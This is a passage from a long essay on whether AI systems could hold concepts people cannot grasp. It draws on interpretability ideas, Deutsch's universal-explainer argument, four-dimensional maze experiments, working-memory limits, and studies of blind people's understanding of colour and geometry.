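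Researchers would start with a pattern that recurs across many inputs. They would strengthen or remove it to see whether the network's behaviour changes consistently, and whether altering a random pattern of the same size has a different effect. They would then repeat the test on fresh data, and try to put the pattern into words only after that. A pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation if it stayed stable and had reliable effects, but every attempt to label it was weak or inconsistent.

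The examples are hypothetical. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch in a computer program, and a picture in which the apparent subject turns out to be background. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers all five, but the feature might be responding to something more exact. In another, researchers steer a model gradually from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. These representations are lists of numbers, and any two such lists have a halfway point, so this one would be interesting only if the model did something systematic there.

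A pattern that nobody can label might be alien, or it might be a concept that people will later be able to explain. Pierucci and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these they mean by "xeno-representation". They introduce the term by contrasting xeno-representations with cases that need no concept people are "themselves incapable of representing", which suggests that xeno-representations are alien concepts. However, their formal definition requires only that no adequate human concept is available, and they hope that people will eventually understand some of the patterns. A xeno-representation under that definition is a machine-only concept, and finding one would not show whether people could learn it.

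Locating a pattern can also provide some understanding of it. Someone who knows which inputs activate a pattern, which other patterns it resembles and what happens when it is removed can reason about it quite well, but may be unable to draw the distinction themselves. A fair test would ask them to sort new examples as the network does, without their instruments. Attempts to teach grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero come close to this test.

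### Unlikely ideas and impossible ones

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, use "alien" in a much milder sense, for research ideas that make sense but that nobody is likely to propose because no existing group of researchers has the right mix of interests. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas about method. One model then scored how well a set of ideas fitted together, and another scored how likely any group of existing authors was to combine them. They looked for combinations, among 3.35 million possible sets of three, that scored high on the first measure and low on the second.

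To test their method, Artiles and colleagues built it using only work published before 2025, then looked for combinations that appeared in papers in 2025. By selecting less than 1 per cent of the candidates, they found these combinations at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. When they favoured unlikely combinations, they found strictly new ones at 3.24 times the chance rate. Every success in this test was an idea that human authors published in 2025. A machine could be very good at finding such ideas, and help scientists a great deal, without having any concept that people cannot grasp.

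The physicist David Wolpert's essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) uses the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that cannot even conceive of a question. There might likewise be something that humans cannot conceive of and have no word for. Wolpert distinguishes the inconceivable from the merely unknowable. Anything inconceivable is also unknowable, but people can easily conceive of many things they will never know, such as what Cleopatra ate on her tenth birthday.

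Wolpert stresses "how horribly limited human language is", and suspects that mathematics shares its limits because mathematicians also write in finite strings of symbols. Pierucci and colleagues take finite strings as the limit of description, while Wolpert asks whether there might be more to reality than finite strings can describe. He recognises that his essay has a problem with self-reference, since he has to use human language and a human mind to discuss what lies beyond them. He considers whether our successors might be able to tell us about it.

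If the successors are computers, they may not be much help, because a computer also manipulates finite strings, whether it is running a spreadsheet or a neural network. If such strings cannot express some part of reality, present-day machines cannot express it either. Wolpert's worry may be justified, but it does not support the claim that machines can already think things that people cannot.

### From universal computation to universal explanation

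David Deutsch, the physicist who thinks that people can understand anything worth understanding, bases his case on computers. He explained it to the podcaster Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), roughly as follows:

1. Explanations are a form of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is computation.
3. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time.
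4. The human brain is a universal computer.
5. People can add to their memory and speed with writing, computers and perhaps one day implants.
6. So people can understand any explanation that any other mind can.

The third step comes from Alan Turing. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time by following a table of rules, such as "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, erase it, move left and go to state 5". In a 1937 paper, which Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) describes as the origin of the modern computer, he argued that a single such machine could do the work of all the others by reading and following their tables. A person with a pencil can follow such a table too, which is the simplest reason to accept the fourth step.

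Harris objected that a superintelligent visitor might have no more luck teaching us than we would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that the chicken lacks memory and the knowledge of how to learn. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is large enough to hold that knowledge, which people already have, but said only some kind of surgery could put it there. The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity* summarises Deutsch's 2011 book as arguing that a creature either can create explanations or can't, and that if it can, there is no limit to what it can explain.

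The astronomer Martin Rees once suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch scornfully compares this to believing in magic, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, which sides with Rees on the grounds that natural selection designed people to reproduce and not to understand black holes. Neither argument is decisive. A limit on what one species can understand needn't involve anything supernatural, and people can do algebra even though natural selection didn't design them for it.

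Deutsch's own example of the chimpanzee is harder to reconcile with his view. If he is right about it, a brain can be capable of running a program but unable to acquire it by being taught. The chimpanzee then cannot in practice acquire language, whatever its brain could do after surgery. Human brains might likewise be able to run a program that people could never acquire by learning. To rule this out, Deutsch needs the claim that explanation is all or nothing, which doesn't follow from Turing's result. A universal computer runs whatever program it is given, but a person who wants to understand something new has to come up with the explanation or learn it from someone else.

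### Running a program by hand

It is doubtful that carrying out a computation is enough to understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. A person could follow a language model's calculations in the same way. To produce one word, or part of a word, a model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications. At one multiplication a second, a person who lived long enough would finish in about 250 years and have the right word without knowing why it was right.

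In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors raise this objection. One says that as a small child he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so could have carried out any computation. He still would have had no idea what the logic was for or how it related to anything else, and he couldn't have worked out again any part he forgot. That seems a good account of what the child's grasp lacks, since he can follow a description but can't use what it describes.

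A defender can say that the man in the room is running the program the wrong way, and that he would understand Chinese if his brain ran it directly, as it runs his own thoughts. This may be true, but it changes the question to whether people can get the program into their heads. Another defender, in the same LessWrong discussion, denies that Deutsch ever equated universal computation with universal explanation. The critic agrees that this is a good point, but replies that if understanding is narrower than computation, it is possible to construct things that people can't understand, for instance by hiding them in complicated patterns.

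In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, compares a network trained to make pictures with one whose weights are random. He thinks the random network's computation is just as sophisticated as the trained one's, but incomprehensible to us because it resembles nothing our own brains do. So equal computing power doesn't guarantee understanding. However, the random network may not contain any concepts, because nothing has shaped it to track anything in the world. There may be nothing to understand about it beyond the arithmetic.

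### Memory and time

Turing's universal machine has unlimited memory, which people lack. Some LessWrong contributors conclude that nobody is truly universal, and that a limit on how much information a mind can handle also limits which theories it can entertain. Deutsch anticipates this objection in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries, and he quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He told Harris that if an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a brain could hold only 100 gigabytes, we could in principle enlarge the brain.

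An explanation can be easy to store but too long for any one person to read. A terabyte of plain text fits on a cheap disk, but a fast reader would need more than a thousand years to get through it without a break. Computers can search and summarise such an explanation, but a summary helps only if the explanation has a shorter version that still makes sense. If the understanding belongs to the person and the computer together, as one LessWrong contributor argues, it is not clear how much of it the person has.

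Implants would avoid that difficulty, but they also change what Deutsch's conclusion means. The same contributor accepts that, with gradual additions to his brain, a future version of him could understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him as he is now. If new brain parts count among the tools people may use, there may be no alien concepts, but then Deutsch has shown only that people could become something that understands everything.

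Human understanding may be limited less by how much people can store than by how much they can consider at once. A notebook can hold a list of twelve interdependent quantities, but the reader still has to see how they fit together. A clever notation or a new concept sometimes lets people treat several quantities as one. No theorem about universal machines establishes how often that will work, or how many separate quantities a person can manage when it doesn't.

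## Experiments on how many dimensions and variables people can handle

Hermann von Helmholtz thought that the human body makes it impossible to imagine a fourth dimension, but the French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that somebody might manage it after a lifetime of practice. Psychologists can now test this, because a home computer can simulate a four-dimensional maze. Other psychologists have studied a separate question, how many variables people can consider at once, and found that the answer is about four.

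### Helmholtz and Poincaré

In *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), Helmholtz thought that people could "represent" curved space, by which he meant imagine the whole series of sense impressions they would have in it. In one kind of curved space, newcomers would think that the most distant objects were perhaps a hundred feet away, and would see those objects swell as they moved toward them. Certain lenses have the same effect, and Helmholtz noted that people who wear them soon learn to judge distances correctly.

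Helmholtz thought that a fourth dimension was different because it would be "something perfectly new" and not a variation on anything we have sensed. We are therefore "by reason of our bodily organisation quite unable to represent a fourth dimension". He accepted that people could still describe and reason about a dimension they could not picture. Geometers can treat a position as a list of measurements and calculate with the list, whatever its length.

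Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), applied much the same test and reached a different answer. He pointed out that the image on the retina is flat, so sight alone does not supply three full dimensions. We learn about solid objects because their flat images change in regular ways as we move, and we know from sensations in our muscles how we have moved. A geometer can also draw a four-dimensional figure as it would look from various positions. Suppose someone saw these drawings one after another, felt a particular muscular sensation with each change, and found that the changes combined according to the rules for moving a four-dimensional solid. That person would have the same sensations as a creature with flat retinas that could move in four dimensions.

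Poincaré concluded that "in this sense" we can represent the fourth dimension. But he thought that people raised in our world would interpret whatever they saw as three-dimensional, and said only that "perhaps" somebody would one day devote a life to it and succeed. A computer game comes close to what he described, since the view on the screen changes according to fixed rules whenever the player presses a key.

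### Finding the way back through a maze

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, gave five adults such a game to play at home. They typically played for 15 minutes to an hour a day for several weeks. Each player looked into a corridor through a window 15 centimetres square. A four-dimensional maze had four straight stretches, each three to six blocks long, joined by three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", arbitrary names for the two directions of the fourth dimension. To help players, the program tinted things red if they lay towards hot and blue if towards cold.

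A corridor that turned in the hot direction looked like a dead end to a beginner. The player had to press a key that rotated the hot direction to the front, and could then walk on. At the end of the maze the word "Point" appeared, and the player turned to aim a pair of crosshairs at where they thought the start was, out of sight behind three corners. The program then displayed the angle by which the player had missed.

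Players could move only forwards and backwards, so they had to rotate each new stretch of the maze until it was in front of them, and every rotation changed where the earlier stretches lay. This meant they could not treat the fourth dimension as a separate label shown by the tint, the way people in an office building can keep track of height separately because they stay upright when they change floors. Players also could not memorise the answers, because the program picked mazes at random from a library of 100, chosen from 12,288 possible ones, and the quickest learner needed only about 30 attempts.

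Somebody who points at random will miss by 90 degrees on average, because any direction and its opposite have errors that add up to 180. But a player could do much better than 90 without any grasp of the fourth dimension, by tracking three of the stretches and ignoring the other. Suppose that each stretch is one unit long. Measured along the four perpendicular directions, the start is then at (1, 1, 1, 1) from where the player is standing, a distance of √4 = 2. A player who forgets one stretch will aim at (1, 1, 1, 0), which is √3 away. The angle A between the two directions is given by

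cos A = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (2 × √3) = √3/2,

so A = arccos(√3/2), or 30 degrees. In the real mazes the stretches varied in length. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player who had perfect three-dimensional skills but ignored one stretch, and its average error was 28 degrees. A second simulated player, which was as inaccurate in three dimensions as Subject 1, averaged 38. They took 28 as the score to beat.

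| Subject | Four-dimensional trials | Minutes spent on them | Average error, first ten trials | Average error, last ten trials | Average error, last ten three-dimensional trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | about 160 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

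Four of the five subjects beat it comfortably, and Subjects 1 and 3 finished with smaller errors in four dimensions than in three. Subject 3 spent less than two hours in the four-dimensional mazes, and Subject 1 less than five and a half.

The players improved in jumps. Subject 1's error fell to about 46 degrees within 20 trials, then stopped improving for more than a hundred. It began to fall again around trial 140 and was soon well below 28 degrees. Subjects 2, 3 and 4 went through the same stages more quickly. Aflalo and Graziano suggest, as one interpretation, that players first learned the keys, then relied on three-dimensional reasoning, and finally gained some insight into the geometry. Subject 5 stopped playing during the long middle stage, so nobody knows whether more practice would have helped.

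Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain may navigate using general rules for handling distances and rotations rather than a built-in three-dimensional map. If so, people can learn with practice to apply rules that evolved for life in three dimensions to other kinds of space, including four-dimensional space.

### Solving the maze with four numbers

Ranxiao Frances Wang, a psychologist who has run her own four-dimensional experiments, objected that people could solve the maze by algebra, without any inner model of four-dimensional space. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) take this objection seriously in their review of the research, *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*.

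The algebra is easy. If you walk north, turn left and walk on, your starting point is behind you and to your left. Likewise, if you turn up or hot instead, it is behind you and in the up or hot direction. Each maze has exactly one bend of each kind, so the turns don't interfere with one another. After you turn left, then up, then hot, the start is to your left by the length of the first stretch, up by the length of the second, hot by the third and behind you by the fourth. A player could remember four numbers and aim with a fixed sequence of key presses.

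A player could beat the benchmark without knowing the right lengths. If the stretches are 3, 4, 5 and 6 units long, and a player who has lost track of the lengths assumes they are all equal, the cosine of the error is 18 / (2 × √86), so the error is 14 degrees. That is half the benchmark and close to the final scores of Subjects 1, 2 and 4. Beating the benchmark therefore shows that a player did not ignore one dimension, but the player may still have used a rule of thumb that covers all four. Subject 3's average of 7.6 degrees is harder to get this way, and probably required some attention to the lengths.

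This rule works even though rotation mixes the dimensions, because each turn moves whatever was behind the player to the side the turn is named after. Aflalo and Graziano argued that the mixing ruled out any simple trick, but they also say they do not know what strategies their subjects used. The sudden improvement after a long plateau would be equally expected whether the players had gained an insight into four-dimensional space or found a good rule.

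This objection is serious only for the stronger claim that the players learned to picture the maze. A person who can reliably point to the start of a four-dimensional maze is using four-dimensional geometry, whether by rule or by intuition, just as a navigator who works out a ship's position on paper is using the geometry of the globe.

Earlier experiments at the University of California, Irvine, show why it is useful to distinguish understanding a space's geometry from knowing the way through it. Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D* describes a virtual building with 18 rooms, where volunteers had to find a yellow box and then hurry back to a red one. They soon got faster, but people can learn a route in any number of dimensions as a list of landmarks and turnings, without knowing how the rooms lie in relation to each other. In a harder test, volunteers walked through three further rooms and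 then had to judge the direction and distance of the first. Everybody improved, but only two people showed that they could take every kind of four-dimensional rotation into account.

### Lengths, angles and hypervolumes

In 2009, Michael Ambinder, Wang and two colleagues showed four adults four-dimensional tetrahedra, the counterparts of a triangular pyramid, as successive three-dimensional slices. The volunteers judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a surface. They got no feedback, so they could not have used their scores to find a trick. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for 29 to 81 per cent of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task.

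Wang later pointed out a weakness in this experiment too. A length is one-dimensional and an angle is two-dimensional, even when they belong to a four-dimensional object. If two corners are 3 units apart in the ordinary directions and 4 units apart in the fourth, the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A volunteer who noticed both separations could roughly estimate the distance without any sense of the whole figure.

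In 2014 Wang asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. For a four-dimensional box, it is the product of the lengths of four perpendicular sides. The adults watched objects rotate and again received no feedback. Their estimates rose with the true hypervolume, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73, where 0 would mean no relationship. Wang concluded that people can form four-dimensional representations.

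Andrew Frank disputed this in a commentary in the same journal, and Wang replied. They disagreed about whether people need a four-dimensional representation to estimate hypervolume. People might instead rely on the object's three-dimensional shadow. Doubling every side of a four-dimensional box multiplies its hypervolume by 16 and the volume of its shadow by 8, so somebody who judged only the shadow would still give larger estimates for larger boxes and appear to have some skill. A stricter test would use objects whose shadows have the same volume but whose hypervolumes differ.

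The same suspicion would apply to ordinary vision, though. A person who guesses the volume of a suitcase may judge by its height and width alone, and nobody concludes that the person cannot see depth. An experiment with a possible shortcut therefore leaves open whether people have the ability.

### Turning four-dimensional objects round

In a 2018 study, Takanobu Miwa and colleagues let people control their view of a four-dimensional cube. They gave each of its eight bounding cubes a different colour and displayed it in perspective, along with the points at which its parallel edges seemed to converge. Volunteers could change the viewpoint by moving those points. After up to three hours of practice, 12 volunteers had to steer to a series of checkpoints in four-dimensional space. Eight reached at least 70 per cent of them, three did badly, and one dropped out.

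In a second test, again with 12 volunteers, Miwa and colleagues showed several three-dimensional views of a coloured four-dimensional cube and asked questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven people scored 70 per cent or more. People usually answer such questions about a three-dimensional cube by turning it over in their heads, but here too the volunteers could have used another method. A four-dimensional cube is bounded by eight cubes, each of which shares a face with six of the others and never touches the one opposite. A volunteer could therefore cross off every colour that touched green in the views until only one was left.

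Later research has moved to virtual-reality headsets. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers two moving wireframe objects, one above the other. One was rigid and the other changed shape as it turned, and the volunteers had up to three seconds to identify the rigid one. The task is hard in four dimensions because a rigid four-dimensional object seems to bend and stretch when we see only its three-dimensional projection.

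Six students took part, including one of the researchers, but the researchers excluded one of the six for scoring close to chance. When the viewpoint was fixed and the distortion ran from side to side, the other five were correct 99 per cent of the time for ordinary cubes and 98 per cent for four-dimensional ones. They did much worse with other distortions when the viewpoint was still fixed, and for one of these their accuracy with four-dimensional cubes was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. When they could move their heads, their accuracy on the difficult distortions rose to about 97 per cent for ordinary cubes and about 90 per cent for four-dimensional ones.

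He and colleagues describe performance as comparable in three and four dimensions because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With only five people, that is weak evidence that performance was equal. In the head-movement experiment, the gap in accuracy fell just short of significance, and volunteers were significantly slower with the four-dimensional cubes. The volunteers also didn't improve much with practice. He and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have used existing visual skills to pick out helpful cues, which is different from learning to see a new dimension. They call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because people extracted four-dimensional information, but there was no evidence that they experienced a four-dimensional object.

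A pilot study in an Aalto University master's thesis, *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, suggests that practice helps mostly with particular objects. Volunteers saw flat pictures of four-dimensional block figures and had to tell a rotated figure from its mirror image. They did little better than chance when both the figure and the viewpoint kept changing and they got no feedback. They did reliably better with feedback. With a single familiar figure, they were almost perfect even without feedback. Someone with a general ability to rotate four-dimensional objects mentally should have managed unfamiliar figures too, as most people can in three dimensions.

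### Success without a picture

None of these experiments shows that anyone pictured a four-dimensional object the way people picture a cube. Scientists can measure how accurately someone points, but they have to rely on that person's account of what they imagine while pointing. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure* reports that people see the outline of a four-dimensional cube keep changing, much as a drawing of an ordinary cube seems to flip between two positions. The outline can take as many as 28 forms, each a three-dimensional view of part of the figure. This supports Poincaré's expectation that people with our upbringing would turn whatever they saw into something three-dimensional.

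People can also learn to act skilfully in ordinary space without a change in how it looks to them. Ogmen and colleagues recall experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice the wearers could ride bicycles through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down. If the same is true of four dimensions, a player could master the maze without ever having the experience that Helmholtz thought impossible. Ogmen and colleagues propose using brain scans to look for activity in the regions that deal with three-dimensional space, and to see whether it predicts what people report or how well they do on four-dimensional tasks. This would help show what kind of processing produces the skill, but researchers would still need people's reports to connect the activity with experience.

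The samples in these studies were tiny. One clear success is enough to refute the claim that no human brain can do a task, so a small sample was enough for Aflalo and Graziano to show that practice can take people past 28 degrees. But four successes out of five are very weak evidence of how common the ability is. Even if the five had been a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of people who could do it would run from 28 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because it included only people willing to spend weeks playing in mazes.

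The failures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Subject 5 and the volunteers who did badly in the study by Miwa and colleagues may have needed more time or better teaching, or may have been incapable of the task. The volunteers in these studies were also adults or nearly adults. Ogmen and colleagues suggest that children might be able to learn to represent more dimensions but lose this ability as they grow up. Poincaré thought people could learn to represent four dimensions if they experienced them from childhood, but no experiment has yet tested this.

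### Five variables at once

Psychologists have found a limit on how many quantities people can keep in mind at once, and it looks much firmer than the limit on imagining an extra dimension. Graeme Halford told the University of Queensland (1998) that people can generally recognise relations between only four variables at a time. Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?*, using graphs of statistical interactions.

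An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose that people rate fresh plain cakes 3 points higher than frozen plain cakes if they are chocolate, and 5 points higher if they are carrot. The effect of freshness then depends on flavour, and this two-way interaction is 5 − 3 = 2 points. If the two-way interaction is 6 points for iced cakes, it depends on icing, and there is a three-way interaction of 6 − 2 = 4 points. A four-way interaction exists if the three-way interaction changes with a fourth variable, such as the season.

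The participants were 30 academics and graduate students experienced in reading such data. They looked at bar graphs about everyday topics and chose the wording that correctly described each one. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed 4 bars, a three-way 8, a four-way 16 and a five-way 32. Larger graphs take longer to read, so Halford and colleagues compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems that had the same total number of bars.

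People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How many variables can we track?* reports that participants said things like "I kept losing information". This description of a four-way interaction gives some idea of the difficulty: the extent to which icing changes the way that flavour affects people's preference for fresh cakes is greater in summer than in winter. Adding a fifth variable, such as the customer's age, makes the sentence almost impossible to follow, although it remains grammatical and may well be true. Halford told the University of Queensland (2005) that all these levels of complexity are logically possible, but the evidence suggests they are "not cognitively manageable".

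Halford measured how many variables people can deliberately relate to one another in working memory, where the mind briefly holds what it is thinking about. It is a coincidence that the limit, four, is one more than the number of dimensions in ordinary space. Somebody in the four-dimensional maze can deal with the stretches one after another, adding each to a running list, and doesn't have to work out how the first affects the influence of the second on the third. The limit also doesn't apply to the brain as a whole, which uses far more information than four numbers to recognise a friend's face in an instant.

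### Grouping and writing down

People constantly get round this limit by treating several things as one, which psychologists call chunking. A baker thinks of creaming the butter, sugar and egg together as a single step. Someone buying paint for a wall can multiply its height by its width and then think only about its area. *Juggling Info* (Kruglinski, 2005) reports that Halford's graphs were presented in a way that prevented participants from chunking. The experiment therefore measured how much people can handle when they can't group variables, and an expert with good concepts will often manage problems with many more variables.

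But grouping works only when the details inside the group no longer matter. The buyer of the paint needs to know only the area, but someone moving a wardrobe through a door needs the height and width, because a tall, narrow opening and a short, wide one can have the same area. High-order interactions are hard to group because each variable changes what the others do, so the details still matter.

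Writing is more dependable because it lets people replace one large comparison with many small ones. For example, a five-way interaction shown as 32 bars can be calculated with 31 subtractions. Sixteen give the effect of freshness in each combination of the other variables. Eight more show how that effect changes with flavour, and then four, two and one more deal with the remaining three variables. Each subtraction involves only two numbers, so a patient twelve-year-old could get the right answer.

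The twelve-year-old could then state the size of the interaction without much idea of what it meant. An experienced statistician could do more with the result, such as draw separate graphs for summer and winter, predict what a particular customer would prefer, and check the prediction against new data. The statistician would be using the interaction reliably without ever holding all five variables in mind at once. The time this takes rises steeply, because each additional variable doubles the number of bars, and with 20 variables there would be more than a million. A person could still check any one of the subtractions, but would need a computer to do them all and some new way of grouping the variables to make sense of the result.

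## What people know about sensations they have never had

If the senses determine which concepts people can form, people who lack a sense should also lack the concepts that go with it. Researchers can test this by studying people born blind, people who gain their sight late, and volunteers who use equipment to sense something new. According to two philosophical arguments, one about a bat and one about a scientist called Mary, people without an experience will miss something, but the arguments don't specify how much.

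### The bat and the scientist

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that understanding how bats perceive the world doesn't show us what their experience is like. Bats find their way in the dark by squeaking and listening for echoes, and people understand the physics well. If an echo returns from a moth after a hundredth of a second, the sound has travelled about 3.4 metres there and back, so the moth is about 1.7 metres away. Nagel argued that imagining yourself hanging upside down and catching insects in your mouth doesn't help either, because that shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. He concluded that there are facts about experience that humans could never have the concepts to grasp.

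In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about light, colour and the brain. She then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what red looks like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

The best-known reply, from Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis, is that Mary gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains an ability that no book could have supplied, even if the book left out no facts about bicycles. Critics answer that people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. A person looking at one precise shade of red knows how it looks, but a minute later may be unable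 to imagine it or pick it out from similar shades. Jackson eventually gave up his argument, though some philosophers still accept it.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the limits of human thought. Both sides agree that before Mary leaves the room, she can describe colour and reason about it but can't picture red. Lewis thought that no truth was hidden from her. If Jackson was right in 1982 that one was, it is a truth about what red looks like, and a machine that had never had the experience would miss it too. On either view, the story gives no reason to think that a scientific theory or a geometrical figure is beyond her.

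### Colour without sight

In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Nagel thought such comparisons were of little use, but that the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people know how colours are organised, including that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

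Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested how far such knowledge goes in 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs were likely to be the same colour, and that two books were less likely to be. These results are almost the reverse of a common view going back to Locke. On that view, Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021), a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

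Kim and colleagues also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. Blind and sighted participants both gave high ratings to manufactured objects, such as cars, and low ratings to natural ones, such as leaves. This suggests that the blind participants weren't just assuming that natural things are alike in every way.

Kim and colleagues then invented a remote island with unfamiliar objects, including green gems that supplied power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the home. They asked blind and sighted participants to guess whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Nobody had seen these objects before, so sight gave no advantage, and the two groups answered almost identically. With real objects, sighted people had distinguished natural things from manufactured ones somewhat more sharply than blind people had.

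The two groups also gave similar explanations of why things have their colours. For natural things, about a third of each group said that they just do, and a similar number described a process such as photosynthesis. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

The blind participants could use the concept of colour to explain and predict, even though they sometimes got an object's colour wrong. The colours of particular objects are easier to learn, because anyone can tell them that bananas are yellow. The experiments did not test whether they could picture yellow.

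In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues studied how blind people infer appearances that nobody has described to them. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have. Both groups guessed more colours for a fairy-tale book than for an instruction manual, and more for fruit sweets than for mild painkillers. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. One blind participant explained that colours in a children's book grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant recalled the books at home. A version of GPT-4, an older language model, trained only on text matched people less closely, with a correlation of about 0.5.

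*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

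Blind and sighted people may also process the same knowledge in different parts of the brain. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, researchers scanned people as they judged the similarity of colour words. Brain activity reflected how similar the colours were, in the visual cortex for sighted people and in areas related to language for blind people. This fits Vlerick's view that a limit on how people represent something need not limit what they can represent.

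Blind people have a great advantage over anyone trying to learn an alien concept, because they grow up among sighted people who talk about colour all the time. Their success shows how much people can learn about a missing sensation from good testimony. For a machine-only concept, the machine or the people studying it would have to provide that testimony.

### Blind mathematicians

Blind people can become mathematicians, even though geometry might seem to depend on sight more than most subjects do. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind in his first year, became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on lenses and the rainbow. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) mention him in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, their study of three blind mathematicians. The three judged spoken statements while in a brain scanner, as did groups of 15 and 14 sighted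 professionals.

The first experiment used statements from advanced mathematics that could be true, false or meaningless, so a person guessing would get a third of them right. The second used simpler statements that were true or false, such as the claim that any equilateral triangle can be divided into two right-angled ones.

| Participant | Became blind | Advanced statements correct | Simple geometry correct |
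|---|---|---|---|
| A | between ages 3 and 10 | 66.7% | 100% |
| B | at age 11 | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| C | before birth | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Sighted group | – | 63% | 79.9% |

C had less mathematical training than the others, which may explain his low score on the advanced statements. The blind and sighted groups both averaged 78.6 per cent across all the simpler statements. The same regions at the sides of the brain were active in both groups, including areas that process number and space.

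The blind mathematicians also showed activity in areas at the back of the brain that normally process vision. Amalric and colleagues could not tell whether this came from mental imagery or from the brain using these idle areas for something else. C, who had never seen anything, reported vivid imagery for the simpler statements about geometry, trigonometry and complex numbers, but none for the advanced statements.

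Three blind mathematicians are enough to show that a mathematician can do without sight, but too few to rule out that blindness makes a difference. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion about advanced mathematics. It adds that blind children do as well as or better than sighted children at various number tasks, though they are less likely to count on their fingers.

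Bernard Morin, blind since age six, was among the first to work out how to turn a sphere inside out. The surface may pass through itself but must not tear or crease sharply, and simply pushing the two halves of a ball through each other produces a crease. Stephen Smale had proved in the late 1950s that a smooth way exists, but his proof gave no method that people could readily follow. Morin worked out intermediate stages and made clay models of them for his sighted colleagues. Leonhard Euler, whom Nautilus mentions alongside Morin, is weaker evidence because he had been a mathematician for decades before he went blind.

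Morin was clearly using the geometry, and he may well have pictured it too. A person can picture a cube by imagining how it feels in the hand rather than how it looks. Blind people learn about three-dimensional space by touching things and moving around, so their success in geometry does not show that people can master a space they have never perceived through any sense.

Sight seems to help with some kinds of spatial imagination. In *Flatland*, the Square encounters a sphere as a series of circular slices, and *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (2026) describes a related task. Participants felt a solid object and chose the matching cross-section from four options. People who had been blind from early in life did worse. The study attributes this mainly to difficulty working out the slice from the solid, since other research gives little reason to think that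 early blindness generally prevents people from recognising solid shapes by touch. In a separate study, ten children who gained sight after years of blindness improved on tests of spatial imagery after their operations.

### Seeing shapes for the first time

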